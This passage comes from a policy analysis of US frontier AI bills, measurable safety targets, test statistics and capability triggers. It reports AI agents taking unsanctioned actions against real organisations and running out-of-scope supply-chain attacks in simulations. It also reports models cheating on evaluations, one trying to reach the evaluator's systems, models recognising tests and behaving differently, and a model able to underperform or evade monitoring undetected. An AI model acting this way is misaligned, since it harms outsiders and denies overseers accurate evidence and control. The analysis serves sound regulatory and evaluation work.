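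Anthropic's proposal of the same month fits that description less easily. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends duties for companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a safety framework, publish a risk report every six months, and start engaging an outside evaluator within six months of enactment.

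Those are procedures with start dates, but one of the framework's enforcement options would also penalize inadequate safeguards. An agency could seek fines for "inadequately mitigated risks" if a company's own assessment or an outside evaluation found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could also seek to ban the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. This would make the adequacy of safeguards legally enforceable, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. However, Anthropic lists this only as a possible approach and says that governments could begin with something lighter.

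An agency would review at least once a year which companies the rules cover, and it might also update guidance. The framework's incident rules are weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, and a loss of control would count as one only if it caused death or injury.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reports describe the usual duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, and narrow conditions for suspending a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would need a federal judge to order it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

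Those figures are the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model at once and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first. Anthropic's approach protects companies better against arbitrary orders, but it could delay action when the danger is already close.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The June export-control order supports his argument. But the FRONTIER Act would also stop other officials from acting on those grounds, so his objection applies partly to both bills.

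Critics also object that evaluators would have to register with the department but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic had warned about this "evaluator shopping" in its own framework and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done.

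The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should do this only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. On 20 October Stanciuc reported that the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it said was "not precise enough".

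### Progress in Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Science Committee had already approved other parts of the June package that month, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte told a conference then that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He said the pieces could be recombined into one bill for a possible vote in December.

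By mid-October, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was in recess until after the November elections. The Senate may produce a competing text. Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's draft was still under revision in October, and ARI's blueprint is a policy paper that Congress would have to turn into legal text.

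## What an AI safety target could measure

Britain can cap emissions across its whole economy because its carbon budgets measure them all in tonnes. AI risk has no agreed unit, and neither the FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk nor the Illinois audit provides one. A target for a particular year would need a quantity that outsiders can measure the same way each time.

The table lists seven candidates. The example targets are invented.

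| Quantity | Example of a target | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Developers together use no more than 10^28 operations a year to train frontier models | Cloud providers and data centres, from usage records |
| Probability of catastrophe | Below 1 in 10,000 a year for each developer | Nobody directly, though experts can review the estimate |
| Incident count | Fewer than five serious incidents a year | Mostly developers, who hold the logs |
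| Security level | Breaking into a developer's network costs at least $1 million | Outside testers, by attacking it |
| Safety spending | At least 20% of research spending | Accountants, once a law defines "safety" |
| Audit coverage | An outside body audits every frontier model before release | A regulator, by counting reports |
| Failure rate in standard tests | Fewer than 1% of runs | Any tester with access to the model |

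### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest of these to count, because cloud providers already bill for it. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a market in permits modelled on the EU's carbon trading scheme:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using their computing power and signs of what the models can do.
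2. It caps the total computing power for those runs over a fixed period.
3. Developers obtain permits, for example at auction, and can trade them.
4. Independent evaluations give each developer a risk multiplier, so one with better safeguards needs fewer permits for the same run.
5. Inspectors audit developers at random, with escalating penalties.

The number of permits would follow from a simple formula:

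Permits needed = computing operations × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10^26 operations and costs $20 million. For a run of 10^27 operations, a developer would need eight permits ($160 million) if its multiplier were 0.8, or 15 permits ($300 million) if it were 1.5. Safety work that lowered the multiplier would therefore save the developer money.

But somebody still has to judge how safe each developer is, a difficulty that counting operations seemed to avoid. The multiplier also makes the cap less firm. If every developer's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.8, the same permits would allow 25% more computing, so companies would have a strong reason to lobby for generous evaluations.

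Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their workloads to stay below the threshold. A more basic problem is that the link between compute and danger keeps changing. A tonne of carbon dioxide will cause about as much warming in 2040 as it does now, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year to hold capability steady.

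A cap on the computing used to train a model also leaves out the computing the model uses afterwards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on an agent's computing during a test changes its measured capability.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes computing power as the common first measure for finding models that need closer oversight. The state laws use their threshold of 10^26 operations this way. Computing power is better suited to this use than to being the target itself.

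### The probability of catastrophe

A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be closest to what people fear. Other researchers, cited by Raman and colleagues, want to define thresholds mainly by the likelihood and impact of harm. Raman and colleagues object that estimates for rare or new kinds of disaster rest on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

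Experience can't narrow that range quickly. Suppose a developer claims that its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the claim is right, the chance of a decade without one is 99%. If the true figure is 1%, the chance is still about 90%. A developer could therefore meet the target by choosing more optimistic assumptions, and events would probably not prove it wrong for many years.

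The magazine Resources draws on the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that a possible catastrophe can justify strong policy even if it is unlikely. This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty because it doesn't require knowing the probability. For the same reason, a regulator can't use it to check whether a company has met a limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Incident counts

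Incidents are real events, but people have to decide what counts as one. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Investigators logged 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced all of them to "a few connected behaviors". If the limit were five incidents a year, whether the industry met it would depend on whether each action counted as a separate incident.

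It isn't obvious who should answer for the agents' actions, since AISI ran the test and two companies built the models. The instructions named several systems as out of scope, but OpenAI points out that the instructions did not explicitly say how the agents could use the open internet.

Broad definitions cause the opposite problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), covers the release of a model, and its text was partly written by AI. If a target counted such entries together with actual break-ins, the total would mostly track news coverage.

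A count of incidents also penalizes careful companies, because a developer with good monitoring finds more incidents than a careless one. Either could lower its figure by watching less. Outsiders catch some of what companies miss. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. A count would be fairer if officials adjusted it for use, for instance by measuring incidents per million hours of agent activity. Even then it would reveal little about catastrophes, because a law aims to prevent the first one.

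### Security level

A security target would require a developer to withstand an attacker of a given strength, so that thieves could not copy its models and its own agents could not easily break out. But attackers improve. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute designed to be hard to attack, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it attacked the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

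A duty to keep out the best AI attacker of June 2026 would therefore have been too weak within months. A better target might use the cost of breaking in, which a tester can measure again with each new attacker. The median successful attack cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same network became 61% cheaper to attack without anyone changing it.

The figures also depend on details that a law would have to settle. AISI's network had no staff responding to the attack, one Windows security feature was off, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A developer could game the test by offering a clean, isolated network that leaves out the old systems and contractors' accounts through which attackers often enter. Good security also reduces only some risks, since it can't stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to the public.

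### Safety spending and audit coverage

Christoph describes safety investment as "largely discretionary" at present, so requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their research spending to safety would add a constraint. But much research serves both safety and commercial purposes, and a company short of its quota could relabel it as safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. A company could also raise the share by cutting its other research, without doing any more safety work. Most importantly, safety research may find nothing useful, even if the company spends the required amount.

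Audit coverage would be easy to raise to 100%, but audits vary greatly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the published text. METR (2026) says it understood the review to concern confidential information and did not change any conclusions because of it, but warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A coverage figure would count this evaluation the same as a government inspection with full access. Coverage is a sensible measure of whether an auditing system exists, but not of whether the industry is safe.

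### "Bounding the Black Box"

Failure rates look more promising because outsiders can repeat a test and compare the results with a fixed limit. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI laws require risk to be acceptable without setting a numerical limit. They propose separating the political choice of a limit from the engineering test of whether a system meets it.

In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability (δ) and the range of conditions in which it applies (ε). Levy and Perl compare this with a speed limit, which tolerates some accidents in return for mobility. In aviation, a function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

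The second stage checks the system against δ. For a car's emergency brake that must recognise pedestrians, it works like this:

1. A tester draws a random sample of images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of each image, for example with glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise.
3. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, they give the chance that a small change causes a mistake.
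4. The tester averages this chance over the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.
5. The system passes only if the upper bound is no higher than δ.

The regulator can also divide the allowance among hazards, weighting each by how often drivers meet it:

(exposure to glare × failure rate in glare) + (exposure to scratches × failure rate with scratches) + … ≤ δ

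The tester doesn't need to see inside the model, and anyone with access can repeat the test. A public body chooses the limit, so a developer could not raise its own threshold, as it can under Illinois law. On small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact failure rate, the method's estimates were within 1% of it.

The braking case is a demonstration on paper, however, and its limit would be impossible to test in this way. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of images needed for 99% confidence:

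Images needed = ln(1/0.01) ÷ (2 × margin²)

A margin of 10^-9 requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images. At a million images a second, that would take roughly 73,000 years. A regulator could choose a looser limit or a more efficient statistical method, but it couldn't simply adopt aviation's figure.

Levy and Perl also acknowledge that their method measures random variation, not deliberate attacks, and that a certificate doesn't cover conditions outside ε. A small sample could miss a rare but catastrophic weakness. With language models, scores often don't follow a bell curve when testers add typing errors, so the formal guarantee fails. They cite research in which trivial changes of wording or format switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. For such models, a simpler approach is to run realistic tasks and count the failures.

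### A worked target

One starting point for a target is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which examined whether the model would attack outsiders when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Another language model simulated the environment, so the attacks harmed nobody. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

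In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people use, on targets outside the permitted scope. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An invented law could build a staged target on this:

- **Metric:** the share of runs, on a standard set of simulated tasks, in which a model completes an attack outside its permitted scope
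- **Baseline:** 29.2%, for GPT-6 Astra in 2026
- **Interim target:** below 1% for models released from 2029
- **Final target:** below 0.01% for models released from 2032
- **Duty-bearers:** large frontier developers.

A regulator then has to decide how many clean runs are enough. If a model fails with probability p in each run, the chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a model exactly at the limit should get through by luck only 5% of the time:

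(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, n is 299, and for 0.01%, it is 29,956. The approximation 3 ÷ p gives 300 and 30,000. By the same reasoning, a small test with no failures proves little. For example, the published percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model. With that sample size, GPT-5.5's result of zero failures would show only that its failure rate was probably below about 6%.

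Cost would not be a serious obstacle. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened network was $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 runs about $5 million. A large frontier developer earns at least a hundred times the $5 million.

The test can fail models that meet the limit, though. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The law could instead allow one failure in 473 runs with the same confidence. The law would also have to count every attempt at the test, because a developer whose model failed exactly 1% of the time would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

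Even the final target would leave some danger. If people used the model for a million similar tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.01% would mean 100 attacks a day.

#### What the calculation assumes

The figures of 300 and 30,000 are valid only if all of these assumptions hold:

- The test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the model will do in use.
- The runs are independent of each other.
- The scorer notices every failure.
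- The developer releases the version it tested, with the same settings.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in use.

The first is already doubtful. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran its own test of 54,218 simulated tasks and flagged 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 0.06%, and the result reverses AISI's ranking of the two models. The two tests measure different things, since AISI deliberately built scenarios resembling recent incidents. But Astra would pass the 1% limit easily on OpenAI's test and fail by a wide margin on AISI's, so whoever chose the tasks would largely decide the result.

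A law could fix the test tasks in advance, as England fixed the rules for its air monitors. This would be less reliable for AI, because developers could train their models on a published test. Secret tasks that change every year would prevent this, but would make each year's result harder to compare with the baseline.

It is also easy to overstate how independent the runs are. If the 30,000 runs repeated 50 scenarios, and a model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the test would contain only 50 separate pieces of evidence. Finding no failures would then show a failure rate below about 6% rather than below 0.01%.

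A scorer that detected only half of the failures would double the number of runs needed. The scorer also needs a rule for unclear cases. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an attack after that reply was unsanctioned.

### When models recognise tests or cheat

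More test runs won't make the measured failure rate accurate if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model attacks in 5% of real tasks but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured failure rate would be 0.05%, and it would pass the 299-run test 86% of the time even though its true rate is five times the limit. If it recognised every test, it would pass however many runs the regulator ordered.

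Models can already tell tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or actual use. The study scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the frontier models also did well above chance.

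Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, and in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Counting how often models mention being tested is not a reliable check, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

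*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also increased the models' situational awareness. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models detecting that they were being tested.

The error could also go the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real might attack more freely than it would outside the simulation. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results. The 29.2% baseline could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

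Cheating causes a separate problem, because it affects what a test score means. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

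| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If a law had required extra safeguards at 50 hours, the same data could have placed Sol above or below that threshold, depending on a scoring rule that few legislators would have thought to specify.

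Cheating is common, too. AISI defines it as an out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to reach a goal, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried it in 12.6% of the institute's tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports attempts by every model it examined and treats its detected rates as lower bounds. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one test that was accidentally impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A model that succeeded in something like this might be able to alter the records a regulator used to count failures.

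These problems make a falling failure rate hard to interpret. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models openly misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. The worked target would record progress whether models misbehaved less or hid it better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

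### Process duties until measurement improves

The argument for regulating only procedures for now is that a badly designed outcome target could damage the evidence needed to design a better one. METR credits OpenAI with not training against a model's written reasoning, monitoring its internal use of models, and sharing incidents with outsiders. An auditor can check such practices today. A company facing a fine for every observed failure would have reasons to train the model to stop writing down suspicious reasoning and to look less hard for failures. Legislators can forbid this directly through process duties, and add new duties as researchers learn what works.

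The main reply is that danger can grow while everyone complies with the procedures. Procedures also give nobody a strong reason to improve the measurements, so the wait for better measurements could last indefinitely. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety to cover the uncertainty. In the worked target, a regulator who suspected that tests understated failures tenfold could set the limit at 0.1% instead of 1%, which would raise the number of clean runs required from about 300 to 3,000. This helps only if the suspected error has some limit, and no margin is large enough for a model that recognises every test.

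The two sides are closer than they seem, because failing a test is more informative than passing it. A clean result may mean that a model is safe or that it detected the test, but a failure in 29% of runs is hard to excuse, even if the exact rate in real use is unknown. A law could therefore block the release of models that fail badly on an independent test, without certifying the others as safe, and continue to require monitoring and incident reports for every model. Developers would object that a simulated attack isn't a real one, so the law should let them rebut the result with evidence from more realistic tests. To prepare for stricter limits, the law could first require every large developer to run the same independently chosen tests and publish the failure rates, without penalizing them for the results. This would provide a baseline for comparison, which Illinois's separate company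 summaries can't.

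## Calendar dates or capability triggers

The invented law above sets limits for models released from 2029 and from 2032. Developers will probably release several generations of models before 2029, and nobody writing the law today can know what those models will be able to do. A capability trigger avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do.

### How much can change before a date

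AISI and Anthropic have both estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 as a whole give about seven months. If either rate held steady, the growth over any period would be:

Growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 23-fold | about 33,000-fold |
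| 7 months | about 6-fold | about 380-fold |
| 12 months (an invented slowdown) | about 3-fold | 32-fold |

At the four-month rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double 4.5 times in 18 months and 15 times in five years. If models could complete tasks today that take a skilled person one hour, then after 18 months they could complete 23-hour tasks, and after five years 33,000-hour tasks, or about 16 years of full-time work. At the seven-month rate, the five-year figure would be 380 hours, a little over two months of full-time work.

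This calculation extends the trend and isn't a forecast. Britain sets each carbon budget about eleven and a half years before its period begins. If task length doubled every four months for that long, it would grow 24-billion-fold, which isn't credible. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say with confidence whether the newest models are still on the trend. A model that can handle tasks 23 times longer isn't necessarily 23 times more dangerous.

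Illinois gave developers just under 18 months to prepare for its 2028 audits. Even if the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles only every seven months, it would grow sixfold in that time. This makes a numerical limit awkward, because a test score written into law in 2026 would still reflect that year's models. An audit duty can cope with the change because the auditor examines whatever models and safety framework the company has in 2028.

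### The four parts of a trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For each it defines a "High" and a "Critical" level. The cyber triggers work like this:

1. **Threshold.** A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.
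2. **Test.** OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It chooses in advance the scores that suggest the model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask experts to investigate further.
3. **Required safeguard.** A High model needs adequate protection against misuse before release, and tighter security during development. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.
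4. **Consequence.** Without adequate safeguards, OpenAI won't release a High model. At the Critical level it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The advisory group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision.

The weakest part of a capability trigger is usually its threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that companies define their thresholds so loosely that people can reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed one. It cites British government advice that thresholds should rest on specific observations, so that several people with the same information would reach the same answer. A calendar date avoids this problem because everyone can agree on whether it has passed.

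### OpenAI's cyber levels

In the safety report for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said it expected its models to reach High, the first cyber threshold, "in the near future". It later released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but took precautions because it couldn't rule this out.

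Within days, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The framework also requires safeguards against a High model acting deceptively or sabotaging work during large-scale internal use. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. It called its wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence.

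The framework's text gives OpenAI limited support, because it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but not as a condition in its list of required safeguards. The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

A similar argument arose over the Critical threshold in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), several safety advocates said that the models seemed to have reached Critical, which would have required a halt. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for doubt. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the level. It later said that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of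 the two models involved, had reached only High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security controls and a pause on internal Astra work that didn't yet meet them. Work that met them continued. In February the company had treated a model that might be High as if it were High, but in August it did not stop all development of a model that might be Critical. The company's best defence is that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it specified new controls at once.

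OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

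| | High: GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Critical: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The company couldn't rule it out | Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, using flaws nobody had known about |
| Access | Extra access for trusted security users | Advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers |
| Misuse | Training to refuse; risky requests sent to a weaker model | Stronger training to refuse; broader refusals for high-risk accounts |
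| The model's own conduct | OpenAI denied that its rules required special safeguards | Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or stop a task |
| Development | Tighter security, but no halt required | Some training paused; stricter isolation and monitoring |

The details of the February measures come from OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, and from Fortune (2026). Those about Astra come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The new monitors can also interrupt harmless work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

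The trigger led OpenAI to delay valuable work, restrict its most advanced product and use computing for monitoring equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. A calendar rule would probably not have responded in time, because the company went from High to Critical in seven months. A regulator that reviewed its rules every February would have known about the move to High but not the move to Critical.

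OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Its framework sets no numerical standard for this. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its training, up from 59% for Sol. Other filters can catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but OpenAI decided whether the combination was sufficient. The company also reported that Astra never tried to attack systems around its assigned task in one simulation, but in AISI's simulation it often attacked outsiders.

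OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In mid-August it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by a definition of Critical unchanged from the 2025 version.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, later versions kept this commitment until version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026.

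Anthropic (2026) defended the old policy's record in part. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it activated in May 2025. But it gave three reasons why the approach would not work at higher levels:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.
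- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments instead gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The think tank RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and as likely to need help from national security agencies.

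Competition made all three worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it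 often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

In an April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and the clarification gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public but not binding. By April it had met two of these goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security. That goal is easy to check, but meeting it shows only that work has started. Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

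OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competition. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must disclose the change publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer.

These exceptions are a strong argument for putting triggers in law. A company that fears falling behind can't easily bind itself, but a statute binds its domestic competitors at the same time. Foreign developers could still continue unless the law also covers models sold in the country, as the EU's does. But a law would not clarify an unclear threshold or make an impossible safeguard possible.

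### The Seoul deadline

Companies have also set themselves deadlines. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each framework was to explain how the company assesses risks, at what point a risk becomes unacceptable without further safeguards, and what safeguards it would use.

Twelve companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and G42, had published frameworks by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed them later in 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. That total doesn't show how many of the 16 companies met the deadline, because it may include late frameworks and companies that joined later. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023, before they made the promise.

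Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

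Aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young field, and the scores measure only what companies wrote. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The Seoul deadline probably helped get documents published, but it set no standard for their quality and couldn't stop companies from weakening them afterwards.

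### Where dates and triggers each fail

A fixed date can arrive too late, after a dangerous model exists, or too early, making companies spend money on a danger that hasn't appeared. Supporters of dates can reply that much of the necessary work, such as governments hiring testers and developers building secure data centres, takes years and is useful in any case. A capability trigger sets no deadline for this work. If the work starts only when a model crosses one threshold, and the next is seven months away, the safeguards may not be ready.

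A capability trigger can also fail without anyone noticing, because the duty never begins if a developer tests badly or a model deliberately underperforms in evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The usual answer is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the duty applies unless the developer can show that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic adopted a version of this in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

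The drawback of reversing the burden is that uncertainty alone can trigger the duty. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research. A law could reduce this problem by imposing moderate duties, such as outside testing and better security, when the result is unresolved, and banning release only when a model clearly crosses the threshold.

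### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine the two is a capability trigger with a latest date. A law might require a developer to protect a model against theft by skilled criminal groups once the model reaches a specified level of cyber capability, and no later than 1 January 2029. If a model crossed the threshold in June 2027, the duty would begin then. If tests failed to detect the crossing, the duty would still begin in 2029. Developers of harmless models would object to paying for protection they didn't need. The law could exempt them if an independent tester agreed, though this would restore some of the reliance on tests that the latest date was meant to remove.

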